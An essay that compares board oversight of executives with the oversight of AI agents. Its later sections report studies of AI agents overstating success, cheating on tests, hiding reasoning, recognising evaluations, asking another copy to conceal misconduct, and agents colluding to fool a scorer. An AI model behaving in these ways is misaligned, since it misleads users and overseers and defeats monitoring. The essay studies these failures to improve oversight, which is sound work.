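Since the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, outside directors have spent more of their time apart from executives. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2015) measures this in director-meetings, counting one for each director due to attend each meeting. For example, a board of ten that meets eight times has 80 director-meetings. Three committees of four members that each meet six times add 72, so committees account for 47% of the total.

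| What Adams and colleagues measured | Companies | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees' share of board activity | Full sample | 36% before the Act | 47% after it |
| Committees' share of board activity | S&P 1500 | 36% before the Act | 52% after it |
| Activity in committees without insiders | S&P 1500 | 21% before the Act | 41% after it |
| Share of all director-meetings held in committees of outsiders only | Sample of the published paper | 25% in 1996 | 45% in 2010 |

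The draft describes the third row as a share of committee activity, but the published figures in the last row suggest it is a share of all board activity. Either way, the share roughly doubled.

*Death by committee*, published by Adams and colleagues in 2021, examines whether directors get less information because of this separation. Its theory is a version of the objection that managers share less when directors go around them. An executive who belongs to a committee has a vote and can influence its decision openly. One who is only invited to speak can influence it mainly through what he tells the committee, so he has more reason to withhold information.

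In a post on their paper, Adams and colleagues report that where committees of outsiders did more of the work, outside directors made less on the company's shares and investors reacted less to their purchases. A one-standard-deviation increase in the committees' share of the work went with a 0.72% worse market reaction when the company announced an acquisition. They estimated that the increase around Sarbanes-Oxley reduced company value by 2.49% when they measured committee work by meetings, but by only 0.45% when they measured it by the committees' stated responsibilities.

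A gap that wide leaves the size of the harm uncertain. Boards also meet more often after their company's shares have done badly, although the 2015 draft found no such link for the proportion of work done in committees. The evidence is a good reason to discuss acquisitions and strategy with the whole board and to give committee papers to the directors who were not there, but not to put executives back on the audit committee, whose job includes checking their figures.

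### Proposals for a different kind of board

Several law professors think that part-time directors cannot learn enough by any route. In 1991 Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman proposed that large investors recruit full-time professional outside directors, who would each serve on about six boards. These directors would depend on investors for their next appointment, so they would have less reason to please a chief executive. But a professional who divided 2,000 hours a year among six boards would have about 330 for each. That is hardly more than directors report spending now, so the proposal would improve directors' loyalty more than their knowledge of the company.

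Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon went further in 2019 with "Board 3.0". Gordon had earlier argued that directors could learn much of what they needed from share prices, but he and Gilson now described the typical director as "thinly informed". Their model is the private-equity firm, whose partners sit on the boards of companies it owns and have analysts to study the business. A listed company would appoint a few such directors to a committee that reviews strategy and give them a staff of analysts, who could rebuild management's forecast from the company's own data instead of asking whether it looked reasonable.

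The analysts' salaries would be small for a large company. The bigger problem might be friction with executives, who would face a second team with its own view of the strategy. Managers of companies owned by private-equity firms accept this, but they often own a large stake in the business and know that the private-equity firm can replace them at once. Studies of these companies can't show whether the analysts help, because the companies also differ from listed ones in their debt, ownership and pay.

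Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson propose letting a company hire a firm to serve as its board, much as it hires an auditor. The firm could send a chemist to one meeting and a tax lawyer to the next, and a scandal at one client would damage its reputation with all the others. But it might also be lenient with a chief executive who could help it keep the contract, a long-standing concern about auditors. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so no listed company there has tried this.

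German law gives the supervisory board a right to information. The management board must report to it on the course of business at least quarterly, on planning at least once a year, and on important events as they arise. Any member can demand a further report, though it goes to the whole supervisory board. The supervisory board can also inspect the company's books. Managers have less reason to take offence at a report that the statute requires of every company, but they still write it. Wirecard's supervisory board had all these rights during the years of the fraud. In 2021 Germany therefore allowed members of the audit committee to question the heads of departments such as internal audit directly, through the committee's chair. The chair must promptly tell the management board about the questioning, which is fair to the managers but also warns them.

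### AI tools for reading board papers

Software can now do some of an analyst's work for directors. Diligent and Board Intelligence, which sell systems for distributing board papers, offer AI tools that summarise a board pack and suggest questions. A director could ask such a tool to compare this quarter's pack with the previous eight and list every target that changed and every measure that was dropped. Doing this by hand would take her days. Executives need not feel bypassed, since she is only reading what they sent.

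In most companies, the corporate secretary's staff configure the AI tool that directors use to read board papers, which gives the staff some control over what it finds. A director who uses a public chatbot instead may expose confidential papers. She may also read the summary instead of the papers, which adds another stage at which a warning can be lost. The evidence available in 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from surveys and suppliers, and it covers how many directors use these tools rather than whether they notice more omissions. A fair test would remove a known piece of information from a set of board papers and compare how often directors with and without the tool notice. The tool would probably help most if the missing figure appeared in an earlier paper.

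## How far AI agents' reports on their own work can be trusted

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out multi-step tasks and reports back to a person or another system. A developer who asks one to repair a database may return an hour later to find a changed program and a short account of the repair. Like an outside director, she did not see the work, and most of what she knows about it comes from whoever did it.

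### Private information in AI agents

Economists call a person who delegates work the principal and whoever does the work the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economic theory of this relationship, and the law on people who act for others, to AI. A user may not know beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised business task, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it did the task well, especially if success is hard to measure. Kolt also cites Roberto Tallarita, who wrote in 2023 that controlling AI is much like governing a company, because neither investors nor programmers can write a rule for every situation.

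US law requires a human agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal what she would want to know. Kolt thinks this duty matters for AI agents too, since they can already deceive people, but nobody has a settled way to establish what an AI agent "knows". A bonus may make a manager behave better, but an AI agent has no use for money unless its developer makes it value money. That would give it a reason to put its own interests before the user's. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. An AI agent that wrongly reports a successful repair may have misread its own test, unlike the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model, who withholds something he understands.

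*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls it a mistake to equate computer agents with human ones, because agency law assumes consent and relies on penalties. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) disputes the expectation that technology will close the information gap by letting people observe everything an AI agent does. It argues that seeing inside a model would not reliably reveal its intent, and that constant monitoring takes substantial resources. The comparison between human and AI agents is more convincing for information than for incentives, because a user can be badly informed whether or not the agent has motives of its own.

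### What replaces the board pack

An AI agent's self-report is its account of what it did, why it did it and whether it succeeded. The user normally gets a summary with a claim of success, such as "all tests pass", and sometimes the agent's reasons. Many models also produce a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an action or an answer. Developers check it for misconduct.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes an agent's plan and report, which the agent writes, from the log of the actions it executed. The report is most like a board paper, and the log is more like the company's underlying records. An agent that takes over unfinished work may also rely on an earlier agent's report, so an error can pass from one agent to the next, as it can between layers of managers.

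### Claims of finished work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these reports are wrong in ordinary programming. The researchers took at most one report from each of 500 randomly chosen sessions and checked its claims against the agent's earlier log and conversation. Of 435 usable reports, 162, or 37%, contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more. Most individual claims were faithful, with about 21% of the 2,356 claims used to test the researchers' detection software being unfaithful, judging from the software's published accuracy figures.

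Some of those claims may have been true, because the researchers also counted statements that went beyond the evidence. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is less reliable than having two people label the reports separately. The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection covering 707 software projects. Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 68.8% of its sessions, so the rate may differ for other agents.

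Yang and colleagues examined another 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then corrected. About 69% overstated success, while only 4% misreported whether an action had happened, when it happened or what it changed. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another described a website as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. In both cases, as with Wells Fargo's figure of 230 dismissals, the evidence was real but relevant to a different question.

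Users have little reason to challenge an agent that claims too little, so these cases probably exaggerate how one-sided the errors are. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 sessions, has a similar limitation because it counts only problems that developers visibly corrected, missing any they fixed silently or never noticed. Inaccurate self-reporting was a frequent problem in those sessions, and its share grew over time. Most problems, of all kinds, took developers' effort and reduced their trust rather than causing damage. In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and under six minutes of recorded computer time.

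Newer models may report more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that OpenAI had made unavailable, Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons used the models' maximum reasoning effort and left out OpenAI's standard instructions discouraging deception, so they do not show how often either model misleads ordinary users.

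### Cheating and disclosure

An agent whose program passes its tests is in effect claiming success, and it can cheat to make that claim look true. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, met this problem when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

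METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
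|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

Accepting every passing program would give Sol a time horizon at least 24 times as long as METR's usual rule would. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating does not solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what Sol can do. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

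*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested whether agents tell the user when they have cheated. The experiment gave three Claude 5.5 models small programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Sonnet cheated in 39 of 180 attempts (21.7%), Opus in 2.8% and Haiku in 1.7%. They always cheated by adding a special case to the program to satisfy the impossible test. While working, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote almost no text that a user would see.

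Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the agent had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The reports on all 55 cheats, including three by Haiku, named the special case. A separate AI model could identify every cheat from the final reports alone, although it also flagged five of 202 honest attempts. This is the best evidence here that self-reports can be useful, and it suggests that asking a direct question is worthwhile. But it comes from one preprint about short puzzles, and the agents had already passed their tests, so they had little to lose by disclosing how they did it.

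### What the stated reasoning leaves out

An agent can describe its actions accurately and still give the wrong reasons for them. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, checking whether it changes the answer, and then looking for the hint in the stated reasoning. One hint in Anthropic's 2025 test was a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, though both models are now old.

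OpenAI used tests of this kind, among others, to measure how much Astra's chain of thought revealed to another AI model. It revealed less than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because it was often very short or empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but did not close on every test. On some health questions, Astra's answers shifted when OpenAI added information about a patient's opinion, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for those answers. Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did, so a less revealing chain of thought does not always mean a less honest answer.

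Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought when instructed to. OpenAI asked models, for instance, to avoid certain words in their reasoning or to write it all in lowercase. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and it then answered correctly.

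A model's written reasoning may read well but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. This is most likely on easy tasks, which a model can complete without it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so written reasoning should be more informative on hard tasks. But Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could.

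OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says its findings are largely based on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. That description is fair for the evidence on evasion, but the system card also reports that Astra's reasoning became less revealing in tests that gave it no incentive to hide anything.

Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI is quite confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it has not found the cause.

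### When a model recognises a test

Managers who know when a director will visit can tidy the factory first. Similarly, a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and researchers would then overestimate how honest its reports are.

OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had the models Sol and Astra redo the last step of each, with another model simulating the tools. A monitoring system flagged misconduct ranging in severity from overstating success to deleting data without permission. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, separately tested whether the models would falsify data labels in a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models.

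| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flags in OpenAI's simulation | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Milder flags in OpenAI's simulation | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Runs with falsified labels in Apollo's test | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |
| Simulated tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra behaved better but also showed more awareness of being tested. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so openly stated awareness does not explain the improvement. But OpenAI judged misconduct from the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the fall in flags could be due to missing evidence rather than better behaviour.

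In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct in those tests were not substantial evidence about Astra either way. Counting such mentions may also understate how often a model suspects a test. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that internal signals suggested one model was considering a possible test in about 29% of transcripts, whether or not it wrote this down.

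These figures show how often models recognise tests, but not how much the recognition changes their behaviour. Ghosh's experiment comes closer, because it ran the same 60 impossible tasks with and without an extra sentence in Sonnet's instructions:

- With no extra sentence, Sonnet cheated on 22 tasks.
- With a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, it cheated on eight.
- With only "This session is recorded.", it cheated on six.
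- With a plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests, it cheated on one.

The recording notice added no new rule, so its effect suggests that Sonnet cheats less when it expects to be watched. But the plain instruction worked best, so some of the original cheating may have happened because nobody had told Sonnet that special cases were unacceptable.

### Training models to admit faults

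Training could discourage a model from admitting faults if admissions lower its reward, much as fear of the audit committee's reaction can discourage internal auditors from reporting risks. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described how they had addressed this by training a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after its answer, listing any instructions it had failed to follow. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer.

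On tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that much of the benefit came from asking for them. That fits Ghosh's finding that Claude models disclosed every cheat in their final reports. But a confession does not undo the fault, and a model cannot confess to an error it has not detected. In Astra's system card, OpenAI lists confessions as one possible addition to chain-of-thought monitoring.

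Punishing bad reasoning carries more risk. Ghosh cites research in which a monitor that read a model's chain of thought caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. When the researchers trained the model too hard against the first monitor, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. METR commends OpenAI for not training its models against the chain of thought.

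### Mistakes, rewards and concealment

Many false reports look like honest mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to fix missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But its routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. As in many of the other cases, the agent had done real work but drawn too strong a conclusion from it.

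Training that rewards reports for looking good could also produce false claims without intention to deceive. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how software will respond to an agent. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. But in another experiment they cite, persuasive answers that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of the judge's comparisons. Such rewards probably contribute to overstated success, but nobody has shown how many of the faulty reports in ordinary programming they explain.

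Evidence of deliberate concealment is narrower, but mistakes cannot easily explain all of it. In response to some of Apollo's follow-up questions, Astra repeated false claims to a person or withheld corrections to data it had falsified. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. These cases show that concealment happens, but they come from contrived tests and selected incidents, so they cannot show how common it is in everyday reports.

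METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. Astra, released less than three months later, had fewer visible faults, and its reasoning revealed less. That could mean OpenAI had made the model more honest, that its misconduct had become harder to see, or both.

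## What it takes to check an AI agent without relying on its report

When an AI agent's misconduct becomes harder to see, its overseer needs evidence other than the reports it writes for her. She can get far more such evidence than a director can get about a chief executive. Managers do much of their work in unrecorded conversations, and no director can replay a month of that work with different instructions. An agent works through software that can log every command, though the log may be too long to read, and a developer can often run the same task again.

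### Reading the record

A log shows which commands an agent ran, which files it changed and what the software returned. An overseer can use it to check whether the agent's claim that "all tests pass" refers to the final version of a program or an earlier one. For a short repair, this check may take a few minutes.

Checking takes much longer when many agents work for days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' shared message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words,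 a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read all the transcripts.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack, a count that one agent's report could not have established. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

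Wijk and colleagues could also test whether transcripts were missing, which a director cannot do with a board pack. They picked 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The test mattered because OpenAI had selected the transcripts. It first supplied about 285 and added most of the rest only for the investigators' third visit. The investigators expanded and revised their findings substantially after each return visit.

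The record was not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

An overseer can find common faults quickly by reading a random sample of an agent's logs in full, but she will probably miss rare ones. If 5% of the agent's tasks contain a serious fault that she would recognise, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading 60 logs. If only one task in 1,000 contains such a fault, her chance is about 6%.

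Developers also use monitoring software that reads every log and flags suspicious actions. Outsiders can test this software with fairly little work. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had also found several at Anthropic in a similar three-week exercise that spring.

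### Running the task again

A rerun can show whether a result was due to luck or whether a new safeguard would have stopped a mistake. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved and found that its new monitoring caught considerably more of the misconduct.

Each rerun costs about as much as the original task and needs the same model, files and responses from other software. An overseer can easily repeat a repair on a copy of a database, but she cannot recreate the first time a customer receives an email. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a clean rerun does not prove that the original was clean. Outsiders may not be able to rerun anything. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

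### Testing and reviewing the output

An overseer who cares only whether a program works can test it herself and ignore how the agent wrote it. She needs tests the agent has not seen, because GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed some of METR's tests by extracting the answers. Her tests will cover only the situations she thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about how a model behaves in other settings.

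People can find faults that no test covers, but they cannot review code as fast as AI writes it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

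| Share of program changes | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Together, the figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

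The company had no obvious trouble as a result. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews that disappeared may have caught few problems, or the harm may take longer to appear. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, since their measures don't cover security incidents or code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic too.

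### Using a second model as the reviewer

AI reviewers can read everything, but several of them may miss the same fault. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would.

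People who have received AI reviews also report mixed results. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a survey about a trial at a large AI conference, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Both studies concern scientific papers, so they are only indirect evidence about checking agents.

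The Hugging Face investigation is more direct evidence. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents that wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. They took a while to notice some errors. The agents often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its conduct look better than it was. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but without AI they could not have done the work in six days.

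Companies run a similar risk when they use AI to measure their own progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far AI had automated its research, using ratings made by its own models. If those models overrate the work of AI, the index will be too high. It could still show the trend if the bias stayed the same, but a new rating model might have a different bias. Surveys can have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that Anthropic's survey on the use of its model provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed.

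### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also search a model's internal calculations for patterns, such as those linked to recognising a test. These patterns may appear even when the model's written output never mentions a test. But finding and interpreting them requires specialists and access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell AI services usually keep secret. A pattern that appears when a model lies might also appear when it writes a story about a liar. For now, inspection is better for finding logs that deserve a closer look than for settling whether a report is true.

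### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders need a developer's permission for most of these checks, and they have usually had little time to do them. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, eight days for a biosecurity group's work on GPT-5.5, and less than a week for two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

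In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with about the same access as employees. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

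On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were now based at the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove passages in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

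Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

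On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or privileged legal advice; model designs only with approval |
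| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
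| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that they cannot read its internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the terms make it easy to hide things. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar complaints, though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In OpenAI's defence, the evaluators can get source code, training data and unreleased models, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can also say so publicly. But a company that chooses whom its evaluators can interview has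 much the same control as a chief executive who chooses which managers address the board.

### Whether the finding about boards applies to AI

Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors helped companies that were easy to learn about and harmed those that were not, although Atanasov and Black's criticism leaves that result in doubt. If the same holds for AI agents, an independent overseer should improve results when she can check the work easily, but may make them worse when she has only a summary, because she will reject some good work and approve some bad work.

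Suppose an agent makes 100 repairs, of which 90 are sound. An overseer who reads only the summaries might reject four of the ten bad repairs but also 18 of the good ones. Her rejections help on balance only if the harm from a bad repair is more than 4.5 times the benefit of a good one. If she has an easy test that catches eight bad repairs and wrongly rejects two good ones, her rejections help as long as the harm from a bad repair is more than a quarter of the benefit of a good one.

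Whether an overseer who relies on summaries is worse than none depends on what is at stake. For routine programming, she could easily be worse. If a bad repair might delete a hospital's records, blocking 18 good ones matters little by comparison. Her review could still do harm if it led other people to stop checking.

Two studies of how people judge AI's work bear on parts of this prediction. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories they could not read. People were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time when two AI models that had the text argued for opposing answers. People can therefore judge well without seeing the evidence if two informed opponents challenge each other. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten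 minutes to judge a model's answers. Training the model to win human approval made its wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither tests the prediction, because neither compares an overseer's decisions with leaving the agent alone. The study by He and colleagues comes closer to real oversight, but it did not vary how hard the work was to check. In that study, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance, even though they went through no more rounds of revision.

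It is unclear whether anyone has tested the prediction directly. To do so, researchers would need tasks whose correct outcome they know, some easy to check and some hard. They could randomly give each task no overseer, an overseer who sees only the agent's summary, or one who can also run tests. The overseers would be able to reject the work. The prediction would be wrong if results on the hard tasks were at least as good with a summary-only overseer as with none, even when bad work did little harm.
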